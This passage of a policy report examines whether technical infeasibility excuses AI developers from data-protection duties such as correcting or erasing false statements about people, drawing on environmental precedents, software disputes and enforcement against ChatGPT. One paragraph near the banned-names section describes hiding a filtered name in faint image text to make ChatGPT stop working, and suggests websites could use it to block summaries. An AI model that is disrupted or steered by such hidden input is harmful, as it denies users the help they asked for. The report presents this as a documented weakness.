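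Protests can also make a forecast look less accurate than it was. If an industry wins a two-year delay, it can use the time to find a cheaper method, even though the original forecast might have been about right for a rule that took effect at once. In 1986, when American officials were estimating the cost of phasing out an ozone-destroying gas used in car air conditioners, no company could commercially produce the compound that later replaced it. By the early 1990s, most new American cars with air conditioning used that compound.

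When complying with a rule costs less than industry predicted, the rule may not have caused all of the savings. Before the United States limited sulfur dioxide from power stations in 1990, some in industry predicted costs of up to $1,500 a ton. By early 1999, a permit to emit a ton cost about $150. Devices for cleaning the exhaust had become more effective, but railroad deregulation had also made low-sulfur coal cheaper to transport, which would have cut emissions even without the new limit.

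Finally, costs can be low because firms do not comply. Harrington and colleagues give the example of OSHA's 1976 rule for coke ovens, which turn coal into fuel for steelmaking. Total spending was far below the forecast, mainly because many firms had not complied, but the cost per unit of pollution removed was higher than OSHA had expected.

### The rules nobody can check

Researchers can check a claim of infeasibility against the result only if the government adopts the rule. This biases the record against industry. Suppose that firms make 100 claims of infeasibility, of which 50 are true. Regulators accept 40 of the true claims and 10 of the false ones, and drop those rules. They adopt the other 50 rules, for which only 10 of the claims were true. A researcher who studies the adopted rules will find that industry was right 20% of the time, when the real figure was 50%. The same bias arises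 whenever regulators are better than chance at recognizing true claims.

Data are also easier to find for some rules than for others. About a third of the rules in the 1999 study used economic incentives, which were rare in practice but produced useful price data. The EPA (2014) had trouble finding comprehensive figures on the compliance costs of its own past rules. *Looking Back at 50 Years of the Clean Air Act* (Aldy, Auffhammer and colleagues, 2020) found that nobody had rigorously evaluated whole categories of rules after the fact, including limits on car exhaust. Jacobsen and colleagues filled part of that gap in 2023.

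Software has no comparable set of studies, so the best available evidence is the four well-documented disputes below. They have the same selection problem, since all four became famous.

### Yahoo and the location of its users

In May 2000 a Paris judge, Jean-Jacques Gomez, ordered Yahoo to prevent people in France from reaching auctions of Nazi memorabilia on its American website. Yahoo said this was technically impossible because it could not tell where its visitors were.

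Gomez appointed three experts, including Vint Cerf, who had helped design the internet's basic protocols. They estimated that Yahoo could identify about 70% of users in France from their IP addresses, the numbers that identify computers on the internet. Many of the remaining users subscribed to AOL, whose network made them appear to be in Virginia. Two of the experts thought Yahoo could reach almost 90% by also asking users where they were. Cerf objected that users could lie and that the question invaded their privacy. Gomez noted that Yahoo was already showing French advertisements to visitors from France.

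In November 2000, a French judge gave Yahoo three months to block French users from its auctions of Nazi items, after which it would owe 100,000 francs a day. Yahoo banned the items for all users in January 2001, saying that the ruling was not the reason. It therefore never tested the experts' estimates of how many French users it could identify and block.

Yahoo claimed that blocking users by country was impossible in principle. It was right that no block could be perfect, and people still get around location checks by routing their traffic through another country. But blocking most of the users in a country was possible even in 2000, and streaming services now routinely show different films in different countries. The underlying dispute was whether the law required Yahoo to block 100% of those users or about 90%.

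### Microsoft and its browser

In December 1997 federal judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered Microsoft to stop forcing computer manufacturers to take its browser, Internet Explorer, with Windows 95. Microsoft said the browser was an integral part of Windows. It offered manufacturers a version of Windows that had none of the browser's files and would not start. Jackson answered that the court had removed the browser in about 90 seconds with Windows' own uninstall command, and that the computer still worked.

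An appeals court overturned his order in 1998, but Microsoft made the argument again in a larger antitrust case over Windows 98. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote a program that removed the means of browsing the web and left the rest of Windows running. Microsoft played a video to show that the program slowed the computer down. The government's lawyer pointed out inconsistencies in it, and a Microsoft executive had to concede that the video was unreliable.

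Microsoft also said that Felten had only hidden the browser. This objection had some merit, because his program left in place the code that the browser shared with other parts of Windows. Microsoft was claiming that removal was impossible in principle, and whether that was true depended on what "the browser" meant. Removing every file that the browser used would have broken Windows, but Felten's working example showed that it was possible to remove the product people used to visit websites. Microsoft later let users of Windows 7 turn Internet Explorer off.

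An AI developer and a regulator could have the same argument about what "removing" a person's data from a model means.

### Napster's last 0.6%

Napster let people copy music from each other's computers. In March 2001 a federal judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, ordered it to block songs that record companies had identified as theirs. Napster first searched for the songs by file name, and users responded by misspelling the names. It then adopted software that recognized songs by their sound.

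By July, Napster said its filter was 99.4% effective. Patel said that was not good enough and ordered the company to stay offline until it had done everything it could to get infringing copies down to zero. An appeals court upheld the shutdown in 2002, and Napster went bankrupt that year without restarting its free service.

The remaining 0.6% would have mattered on a large network, letting through 60,000 of every 10 million forbidden copies that users attempted. Napster objected that nobody knew how to build a perfect filter and that perfection was impossible in principle. The first claim was right, since no company had a filter that never failed. Nobody has refuted the second, and an open system in which users can disguise files may always let some through.

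Napster was right about infeasibility, but this did not help it, because it could still obey the order by switching the service off. The Supreme Court had similarly said that a power station can always comply by shutting down. Napster is a worse precedent than Yahoo for a developer that expects to be excused because perfection is impossible.

### OpenAI and copyrighted text

OpenAI told a House of Lords committee, in evidence that became widely known in January 2024, that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". It said copyright covers almost every kind of human expression, including blog posts and scraps of computer code. It added that a model trained only on books and drawings more than a century old would not meet people's needs.

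Taken literally, the claim is hard to dispute, but it does not settle the question that matters to publishers, which is whether a developer can do without text it has no license to use. A developer can use copyrighted text with permission. Openly licensed text is usually still under copyright, but anyone may reuse it, often on conditions such as giving credit.

In June 2025 a group that included the non-profit research organization EleutherAI released the Common Pile, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. The group used it to train two models called Comma, each with 7 billion weights. The models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained on unlicensed text with a similar amount of computing power. Comma did well on tests of knowledge and programming, and less well on some tests of everyday common sense.

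Comma shows that a useful language model doesn't need unlicensed text. It does not refute OpenAI's claim about leading models, because the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 was the smallest of its family, and even the largest was well behind GPT-4 in 2023. The largest models need far more text, and the supply of openly licensed writing is limited. Testing OpenAI's claim properly would require training a much larger model on licensed data and comparing it with an otherwise similar model trained without that restriction.

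By "impossible", OpenAI therefore seems to have meant that the product would be worse or that licenses would cost too much. It had already begun paying for some text, signing agreements with the Associated Press in July 2023 and the publisher Axel Springer that December. In 2024 HarperCollins offered authors a deal in which an AI company would pay $5,000 per title for a three-year license, split equally between author and publisher. At that rate, licensing 100,000 books would cost roughly $500 million. Buying rights to billions of web pages from millions of owners would be much harder, and nobody has published a credible estimate of the cost.

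## What the law requires of AI models and whether impossibility is an excuse

A claim of infeasibility helps a developer only if the law gives it some weight. The GDPR does so in some articles but not others, and the authorities that enforce it disagree about how those articles apply to language models.

### Which words force technology

Article 5(1)(d) requires the controller to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify data that are inaccurate for the controller's purposes. Only the second duty allows for technical difficulty, since a step that nobody can take is hardly reasonable.

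The table compares this with other provisions that matter for a chatbot.

| Article | What the controller must do | Allowance for technology or cost | Forces or follows technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5(1)(d) | Keep data accurate, and erase or rectify inaccurate data | "Every reasonable step", in the second part only | Some of each |
| 16 | Rectify inaccurate data when the person asks | None | Forces |
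| 17(1) | Erase data when the person asks, on grounds the law lists | None | Forces |
| 17(2) | Tell other controllers about an erasure request if it had made the data public | "Available technology and the cost of implementation" | Follows |
| 19 | Tell everyone it gave the data to about a correction or erasure | No duty if this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort | Follows |
| 25 | Design its systems to put the data protection principles into practice | "The state of the art" and "the cost of implementation" | Follows |

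Articles 17(2), 19 and 25 contain an exception for technology and cost, so the legislators evidently knew how to write one. Articles 16 and 17(1) contain no such exception. Article 17 has exceptions for matters such as free expression and legal claims, but none for a controller that does not know how to erase the data. The maximum fine for breaching the duties of accuracy, rectification or erasure is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which is twice the maximum for breaching Article 25.

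Tying the legal standard to the "state of the art" gives a developer a reason to keep quiet about any reliable way to correct its models, because demonstrating one would raise the standard for the developer as well as its rivals.

Under Articles 11 and 12(2), a controller that cannot tell which data belong to the person making a request does not have to collect extra information just to find out. It can refuse the request if it demonstrates that it cannot identify the person. Grasshoff and colleagues quote guidance from the French data protection authority, the CNIL, that identifying a particular person within a model "does not seem possible today, in the general case". They warn that developers could use this exemption as a loophole if authorities interpret it too broadly. Article 11 partly closes the loophole, because the exemption lapses if the person supplies information that makes identification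 possible. Schrems, for example, could supply the question that produces his wrong date of birth. This would be enough to find the false answer, but not to find what else the weights contain about him.

Article 19 matters most to developers that share their models. Personal data in one model can spread to an unlimited number of others that people build from it, often without the original developer's knowledge. The developer could fairly claim that telling all of those people about a correction is impossible, but it would still have to correct its own model.

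### Impossibility as a defense

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, set up a taskforce on ChatGPT in 2023. In its May 2024 report, the taskforce stated that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance". It relied on Article 25 of the GDPR, which applies from the moment a controller decides how it will process data. On this reasoning, a developer that chose a design it could not correct is responsible for the resulting non-compliance.

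A weakness of this argument is that Article 25 is one of the articles that take the state of the art into account. If nobody knew how to build a correctable language model when OpenAI designed ChatGPT, Article 25 did not clearly require one. But OpenAI could still have removed more personal data before training, or kept the chatbot from answering questions about private individuals.

The taskforce accepted that the purpose of training ChatGPT was not necessarily to provide accurate information. But it considered that the duty of accuracy still applied, because users are likely to believe what ChatGPT tells them about people. It found warnings about made-up answers useful but not sufficient. It also noted that OpenAI steered people towards erasure when it could not rectify their data. These views were preliminary and did not bind the national authorities.

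Britain's data protection authority, which enforces a law with the same wording on accuracy, put more weight on what a model is used for. It concluded in 2024 that a model that helps game designers invent characters does not need to be accurate, but one that summarizes customers' complaints does. A general chatbot does both kinds of work, often for the same person, so under this approach its developer's duty changes from one question to the next.

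The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has allowed for technical limits for search engines. Google could not check every page it indexed for sensitive data, such as health details. In 2019 the court held that a search engine had to comply within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", which in practice meant checking a page when someone complained. In 2022 it added that people who want a link removed because the page is false must supply reasonable evidence, and that the search engine does not have to investigate for them.

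An AI developer could ask for the same treatment, which would require it to handle complaints but not to build a model that never errs. The comparison is imperfect because a chatbot composes the false statement itself, while a search engine links to pages that other people wrote. The court was also stricter in December 2025 with Russmedia, the owner of a Romanian website where someone had posted a fake advertisement offering a woman's sexual services. The court held that the site had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them.

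Even where impossibility does not excuse a breach, it can affect the consequences. Authorities must consider a controller's technical measures when setting a fine, and the Court of Justice held in 2023 that they can fine only intentional or negligent breaches. They can also give a controller a deadline to comply. Similarly, in *Union Electric*, the US Supreme Court ruled that infeasibility could not affect the decision on the limit, but let the company raise it later.

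### Whether a hallucination is personal data

These duties apply to a false sentence about a real person only if the sentence is personal data, which the GDPR defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The definition does not require the information to be true, and a right to rectify inaccurate personal data would make little sense if it did.

The Court of Justice interpreted the definition of personal data broadly in 2017, in a case brought by Peter Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant who wanted to see his marked exam paper. The court held that information relates to a person if it is linked to them by its content, purpose or effect. ChatGPT's statement that Arve Hjalmar Holmen had murdered two of his sons was linked to him by its content and by its likely effect on readers.

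The opposing argument is that a language model does not report anything about anyone, but produces a probable series of words that may include a name. If a user asks for a story about a burglar called John Smith, the result does not relate to any of the thousands of real John Smiths. Jansen's test, which depends on whether a sentence reads as fiction or fact, handles this example well. But when readers will take a sentence as fact, how it was produced seems a poor reason to exclude it. A newspaper that chose a man's criminal convictions at random would still have published information about him.

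The Nowak ruling may help developers in another way. The court said that a candidate's wrong answers were not inaccurate data, because the purpose of keeping them was to record what he knew at the time. A developer might similarly argue that a chatbot's answer is an accurate record of what the model produced. That would be a good defense of a stored conversation log, but it is less convincing for the answer on the user's screen, since most people who ask for a date of birth want to know when someone was born.

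### Whether a model stores personal data

Erasure also raises the question of whether a model's weights contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority said in July 2024 that they do not. It argued that a language model breaks text into tokens and keeps only abstract relationships between them, and that recovering training text through attacks usually takes disproportionate effort. On this view, people could demand correction or erasure of what a chatbot receives and produces, but not of anything in the model. If Hamburg is right, an output filter may be all the law requires after training.

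The EDPB took a different view that December in Opinion 28/2024, which the Irish authority had requested. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant both that someone could extract the data directly from the model and that a user could obtain them, even by accident, through ordinary questions. Authorities must decide case by case and consider every method people are reasonably likely to use to get the data. A developer needs documents to support its claim of anonymity. A model that readily gives the right birth dates of public figures would have trouble passing this test.

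Hamburg's claim about language models in general is hard to reconcile with the opinion, but the technical question of whether models store their training data is still disputed. In copyright cases decided within a week of each other in November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, while the High Court in London held that an image generator's weights did not store copies of the pictures used to train it.

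The EDPB's opinion also suggests that a developer that says it cannot remove one person's data could face a much harsher order. If a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully, an authority can order it to erase the unlawfully processed part of the training data. Where that is not possible, the authority can order it to erase the entire dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate.

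The CNIL is more lenient about cost. It considers retraining the most reliable way to erase data from a model, but in guidance quoted by Grasshoff and colleagues, it acknowledges that retraining "comes at a very high cost" and that the controller may in principle reject a request for this reason. It treats output filters as a fallback when other measures are disproportionate. The legal basis is that data protection has to be balanced against other rights, including the freedom to run a business. Juliussen and colleagues, whom Grasshoff and colleagues also quote, disagree. They argue that people can demand full retraining under Article 17 because it is the only method with a proven guarantee.

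Both readings have problems. The wording of Article 17 supports Juliussen and colleagues' reading, but retraining a leading model for each request would be absurd, and even yearly retraining would leave some people waiting for months. The CNIL's reading avoids this, but it gives developers of the largest models the best excuse, because those models cost the most to retrain. It also allows cost as an excuse, although Article 17 does not mention cost.

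Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the biggest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Its report *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) reviews its dealings with AI developers from 2021 to 2025. Companies voluntarily discuss new products with the commission, which tries to influence the design before launch. The report's observations on AI have separate chapters on transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimization, children and automated decisions, but none on accuracy, rectification or erasure. This omission is unfortunate because the months before launch are when a regulator could most usefully ask how a developer plans to correct its model.

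### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Two of its provisions would affect how much developers have to erase, though it would not rewrite the accuracy rule or Articles 16 and 17.

The GDPR generally forbids companies from processing sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or sexual orientation, yet any developer that copies much of the web will collect some. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* points out that a strict reading would make large-scale training permanently unlawful.

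The *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a February draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, kept the Commission's solution. Under the draft, developers must try to avoid collecting sensitive data and must remove any they find. If removal takes "disproportionate effort", such as re-engineering the model, they must instead keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

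The governments then changed the test. The May draft excused developers if erasure was impossible or disproportionate, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. The Council of the EU's June note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), explains that the next version added the words "technically impossible" and a duty to erase "without undue delay". The position the governments agreed in October also refers to technical impossibility, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

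Under the Commission's wording, a developer could justify a filter by showing what retraining would cost. On a literal reading of the Council's wording, the developer would have to retrain at any price, because retraining is technically possible. But the governments may have meant only that removal must be impossible in the finished model, and the two tests would then often give the same result. Under either wording, EU law would expressly accept an output filter in place of erasure for some data. The EPA required Kennecott to do research in return for a similar concession, but the Commission's version had no such requirement.

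The other provision, on the legal basis for training, would state in the GDPR that developers can process personal data for AI without asking for consent, because they have a "legitimate interest" in doing so. People can currently demand the deletion of data that a company has processed unlawfully, but they lose that ground for erasure if training is lawful.

People could still object to the processing of their data, and a successful objection is also a ground for erasure. The Commission proposed an unconditional right to object, which might have left developers with more erasure requests than they get now. The Council's October version instead refers to the existing right, which a company can override if it has compelling reasons.

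Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reports that EU governments opposed this provision in April. In June the Council of the EU still opposed a special article for AI, partly because several governments wanted the GDPR to stay neutral between technologies, but its October position restored the provision as Article 88bis.

The dispute over Article 88bis is partly about its meaning. noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement published two days after the vote, describes the article as "digital expropriation" and says that companies would automatically have an overriding interest. KIberblick reads it more narrowly, because companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. On that reading, the article mostly confirms what developers already do. The EDPB had made the same point in its 2024 opinion, so its *Digital Omnibus*,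 a summary of a February 2026 joint opinion, calls a specific provision unnecessary.

Supporters of the Digital Omnibus argue that simpler rules would help European companies compete. Irish minister Thomas Byrne said the package would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation", as Lexie White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Some businesses wanted more simplification, and the Swedish employers' confederation, Svenskt Näringsliv, complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council was retreating from it.

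Critics reply that large American companies, which already hold the most data, would benefit most. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objects that the exception for sensitive data would weaken protection most in large and opaque systems. This worry is fair because outsiders cannot easily check whether removing the data really is disproportionate. The EDPB nevertheless welcomed an exception for data that developers collect incidentally, provided that safeguards cover the whole life of the model. The present position seems hard to defend, because the law forbids something that every developer of a large model does and that authorities mostly tolerate.

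None of this was law in early December 2026. The Council of the EU announced the governments' negotiating position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The European Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027, and negotiations between the two can start only then. Ströbele Romero (*EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, 2026) found the camps in Parliament still far apart in October, so the text may change again.

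### The AI Act's accuracy duty

The EU's AI Act has its own accuracy rule, but it covers only systems the act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy and to perform consistently, and their makers must state the level of accuracy in the instructions. The act takes account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, so what it requires depends partly on what current technology can do. The accuracy rule doesn't apply to a general chatbot that tells a user when Max Schrems was born.

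The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it in a separate part of the Digital Omnibus. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026) reports that the member states' ambassadors confirmed the deal in May and that it took effect in July. Article 15 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to most high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The Commission had wanted the duties to start once it decided that technical standards and other help were available, with these as the latest start dates. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, so firms know when they must comply, but they have also seen the EU move a deadline because standards were late.

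The AI Act can also conflict with the GDPR. Grasshoff and colleagues note that unlearning can damage a model, so the maker of a high-risk system might be reluctant to erase someone's data for fear of breaching Article 15 of the AI Act.

### California and China

California has passed a law that settles the question dividing Hamburg and the EDPB. AB 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the state's main privacy law so that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". As in the EDPB's opinion, the test depends on what people can get out of the model, so nobody has to decide in what sense the weights contain personal information.

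California's duties are narrower than Europe's. Californians can ask a business to delete only the information it collected from them, and the law excludes most lawfully public information, which probably exempts much of what developers copy from the web. A business must make "commercially reasonable efforts" to correct information when asked. That wording gives developers a clear basis for arguing about cost, whereas in Europe they have to rely on general principles such as proportionality.

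China considered a much stricter rule. In April 2023 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft measures for generative AI that would have required generated content to be true and accurate and providers to guarantee that their training data were truthful. If a model produced forbidden content, the provider would have had to filter it and, within three months, retrain or otherwise improve the model to prevent it from producing the content again. The rule would have been fully technology-forcing because it set a performance standard that no chatbot could meet and a short deadline.

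The regulator dropped the most demanding parts after consulting companies and the public. The final measures, in force since August 2023, require providers to take "effective measures", suited to the type of service, to make content more accurate and reliable. Providers must still correct a model that produces illegal content, for example by further training, but no longer have to do so within three months. The change came within three months, before anyone had tried to comply, so it provides no evidence of what Chinese developers could have achieved under pressure. But it suggests that even a government with great power over its companies did not want to test whether they could comply.

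China's general privacy law, in force since 2021, goes further than the GDPR in accepting impossibility as an excuse. Where deletion is "technically difficult", a company may keep the data but must stop using it for anything except storage and security. This exception is poorly suited to language models, because a developer cannot easily stop using one person's data in the weights while still using the weights.

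### Paying for harm instead

Liability could avoid the argument about feasibility. Developers would decide how accurate to make their models and then pay for the harm that the models' false statements cause. A developer that could prevent errors cheaply would do so to save money, and a regulator would not need to know which methods work.

In 2023, the American law professor Eugene Volokh argued that courts could hold AI companies liable for negligence under defamation law, for example if a company learned that its chatbot was making a false accusation against someone and failed to block it. His test still involves some judgment about feasibility, because a court must decide what precautions were reasonable.

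The EU supplements its data protection duties with liability. Article 82 of the GDPR already lets people claim compensation for harm, including distress, caused by a breach of the regulation. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive that would have made it easier to prove that an AI system caused harm, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. A revised directive on defective products will treat software as a product if it goes on sale after 9 December 2026. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not damage to reputation, so it would rarely help someone a chatbot has accused of a crime.

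Liability works badly when victims do not know they are victims. Suppose a chatbot makes 1,000 harmful false statements a year, each doing €10,000 of damage, and a filter costing €1 million would prevent half of them, averting €5 million of harm. If only one victim in 50 finds out, sues and wins, the developer pays 20 × €10,000, or €200,000 a year. The filter would save the developer only €100,000, so it would not buy one. A court could make up for this by multiplying the damages by 50, but European courts generally award only what the claimant lost.

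It is also a poor substitute for rectification and erasure, which do not depend on proof of harm. A person may want accurate data erased before anyone misuses it, and Schrems would have trouble showing that a wrong birthday had harmed him.

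## What orders and complaints have made AI developers build

Regulators began enforcing data protection law against ChatGPT in March 2023, which has given more than three and a half years of evidence about how OpenAI responds to pressure. The first results, in Italy, also came the fastest.

### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It said that the company had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, had not told people it was collecting their data and did not check users' ages, and that ChatGPT's answers about people were not always true. OpenAI switched the chatbot off in Italy the next day. The lawyer Wery (2023), in *ChatGPT interdit en Italie*, called the order hasty and thinly reasoned.

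On 11 April the Garante listed its conditions for lifting the order.

| Condition | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Explain to people how it uses their data for training | A new notice and a longer privacy policy by 28 April |
| Let people object to this use, even if they have never used ChatGPT | An online form by 28 April |
| Let people correct false data, or have the data erased if correction is technically unfeasible | A way to request erasure by 28 April, but no correction |
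| Ask users' ages at once, and introduce proper age checks by the end of September | Users had to state their age from 28 April, but the Garante later found the checks inadequate |
| Run an information campaign in the Italian media | According to the Garante's later decision, OpenAI failed to do so |

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, 17 days after the Garante set its conditions. Only the condition about false data might have required new technology, and it allowed an exception. OpenAI used the exception, telling the Garante that it was "technically impossible, as of now, to rectify inaccuracies". The Garante accepted this, so OpenAI did not have to look for a way to correct its models.

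Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that OpenAI would not have made these changes voluntarily. That is probably true of the rights for people who had never used ChatGPT. But the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada reports that OpenAI had already published a form in February 2023 for users who did not want it to train on their conversations. The Italian order may have sped up some work already under way.

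### A fine that had nothing to do with accuracy

The Garante kept investigating, and in November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign across radio, television, newspapers and the internet. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* lists the breaches behind the fine: an unreported data leak, no legal basis for training, a poor privacy policy, missing age checks and failure to run the earlier campaign. Inaccurate statements about people were not on the list, so even if OpenAI had paid, the fine would have given it little reason to make ChatGPT more accurate.

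OpenAI called the fine disproportionate. According to Dataconomy's *Italy slaps OpenAI with a €15M fine over GDPR breach in ChatGPT* (2024), the company said the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue during the period, which implies revenue of a little over €750,000. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, so the fine was less than a sixth of the cost of training such a model again.

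A court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The court considered only the first of OpenAI's ten objections. As PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) explains, the judge held that Italy had no right to judge OpenAI, not that OpenAI was innocent.

Under the GDPR, a company with a European headquarters deals mainly with the data protection authority of the country where that headquarters is. OpenAI had no European headquarters when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act against it. On 15 February 2024 it transferred its European users to an Irish subsidiary. ITPro's *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* described the transfer at the time as an effort to reduce regulatory friction. The Garante issued its fine nearly nine months later.

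The Italian fine had been the only final decision by any European authority about the launch of ChatGPT. Spain, France, Poland and several German states had also opened investigations in 2023. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum article, an official from another country said shortly after the fine that its decision on OpenAI was ready. No other authority had published a decision by the time the Italian fine was annulled.

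### Two complaints that ended up in Ireland

In April 2024, noyb filed a complaint in Austria asking that OpenAI correct or erase a wrong date of birth for Max Schrems. OpenAI offered only to block the date in answers to certain prompts. Fortune reported that the company also did not disclose where the date had come from. An explanation might have shown whether the model had copied or invented the date, but OpenAI may not have known.

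The Austrian authority is supposed to decide such cases within six months. According to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the authority concluded only in September 2024 that it could not decide the case alone, and the file reached the complaints unit of Ireland's Data Protection Commission in January 2025. In the autumn of 2026, noyb's case list, *Artificial Intelligence*, still showed the complaint as pending after two years and five months.

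In March 2025 noyb filed its second complaint, for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the Norwegian whom ChatGPT had described as a murderer. It was more technically ambitious than the first, asking Norway's authority to make OpenAI fine-tune its model to eliminate inaccurate results. noyb directed the complaint at OpenAI's American company, hoping to keep the case in Norway, but by June the Irish authority was handling both complaints. noyb's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists the second as pending. By early December 2026 neither complaint had produced a published decision.

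ChatGPT had stopped telling the false murder story about Holmen before noyb complained. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway* reports that noyb attributes this to an update that made the chatbot search the web when asked about a person. OpenAI had launched its search feature in October 2024, largely to compete with Google. So Holmen got most of what he needed from a product that OpenAI had a commercial reason to build. He and noyb still worry that the false story remains in the model, since searching the web would not remove it.

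The Irish authority has closed at least one other complaint against OpenAI. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) concerns someone who asked OpenAI in June 2023 for a copy of all their personal data, including any in its training text. After 16 months, OpenAI replied that it had not indexed its training text by person. It could search for a unique identifier such as an email address, and had found no match for this person's identifier, but such a search would miss anything else the text contained about them. It promised to filter the person's verified details out of future training.

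The complainant had written in October 2024 that they were still dissatisfied. They did not answer a later letter about whether they accepted the outcome, and the commission recorded the complaint as settled amicably. OpenAI did not have to build anything beyond the filters it already used.

### The names ChatGPT would not print

Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, got a quicker response by threatening to sue. In 2023 ChatGPT was telling people that he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had helped expose the crime. That March, his lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to fix the problem. According to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*, a reader noticed about a month after the threat that ChatGPT broke down when it reached the name "Brian Hood".

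In late 2024 users found that five other names had the same effect: David Mayer, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Turley, a law professor, had written that ChatGPT had defamed him. Scorza sat on the Garante's board. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that typing any one of three of these names anywhere in a conversation made ChatGPT answer that it was unable to produce a response.

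The cause was an output filter, which an Ars Technica article reprinted in the AI Incident Database describes as a hard-coded check that stopped the model's answer before it reached the user. Willison (2024), in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, noted that the names worked normally in the version OpenAI sells to software developers. The filter was therefore part of the ChatGPT app, and a business using the developer version could get answers about Hood that ChatGPT users could not.

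The filter blocked a name regardless of which person it referred to. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not use ChatGPT to sort the class list, and a job applicant called David Faber could not get help with a CV. The filter also let other people disrupt ChatGPT. Riley Goodside, an engineer known for finding such weaknesses, hid the name "David Mayer" in faint lettering in an image, and ChatGPT stopped working when it read the image. A website could have used the same trick to keep ChatGPT from summarizing its pages. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and unblocked the name within days.

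These side effects gave OpenAI a reason to develop a more precise filter, and by May 2026 the company could block single details about a public figure. The crude filter had taken about a month to produce, while the better one took up to three years. The better filter removed OpenAI's objection to blocking only Schrems's date of birth, but it still cannot correct the date.

### What the Canadian investigation produced

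Four Canadian privacy authorities investigated OpenAI from the spring of 2023 until May 2026. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada lists the changes OpenAI made during the investigation, which go further than those in Italy. Besides the more precise filter, two of the changes look like new technical work.

Orders and complaints led OpenAI to build a tool that masks personal details in training text. OpenAI previously cleaned the conversations it trained on with another company's software, which it said missed kinds of identifiers that its own tool catches. It also said the tool can leave in information of public interest about public figures. OpenAI had called removing all personal information infeasible and still has not done it, but it found a way to remove much more than before. The investigators saw results from OpenAI's own evaluations of the tool but did not test it independently.

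The other is a new way of handling requests for correction. When somebody asks about a person who has requested one, OpenAI can nudge the model to search the web and use what it finds. Unlike a blocklist, this can replace false information with correct information, but only if the correct information is online, which is more likely for a politician than for a private person.

OpenAI did not develop a way to remove one person's data from a finished model. The federal commissioner accepted the changes and declared the case conditionally resolved. The authorities of British Columbia and Alberta were stricter, finding that OpenAI had not obtained the consent their laws require for the data it copied from the web, and could not obtain it. They joined the other authorities in making recommendations and said they would monitor the company's progress, but they did not order it to stop.

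The investigators cannot show that their questions caused all of these changes, because web search and better accuracy also help OpenAI sell ChatGPT. Their questions are more likely to have prompted the retention schedules, clearer notices and easier data exports that OpenAI promised, since few customers choose a chatbot for such things.

Regulators have also stopped companies from training on certain data. This protects people's data but does not require the companies to invent anything. In 2024 the Irish authority persuaded Meta to delay training on Europeans' public posts for nearly a year. Meta went ahead in May 2025 after adding clearer notices, a better objection form, output filters and steps to make the data less identifiable. The Irish authority also took X to court, and X agreed to permanently stop using certain European posts to train its chatbot, Grok. Italy has blocked the Chinese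 chatbot DeepSeek since January 2025 because its developer did not engage with the Garante's demands.

### Deleting the whole model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has gone further and ordered companies to destroy finished models. In 2021 it reached a settlement with Everalbum, whose app, Ever, stored people's photographs. The FTC said the company had used customers' photographs to develop face recognition without properly asking them, and had kept the photographs of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the photographs, the numerical descriptions of faces made from them, and every model developed with them, and confirm the deletion in a sworn statement.

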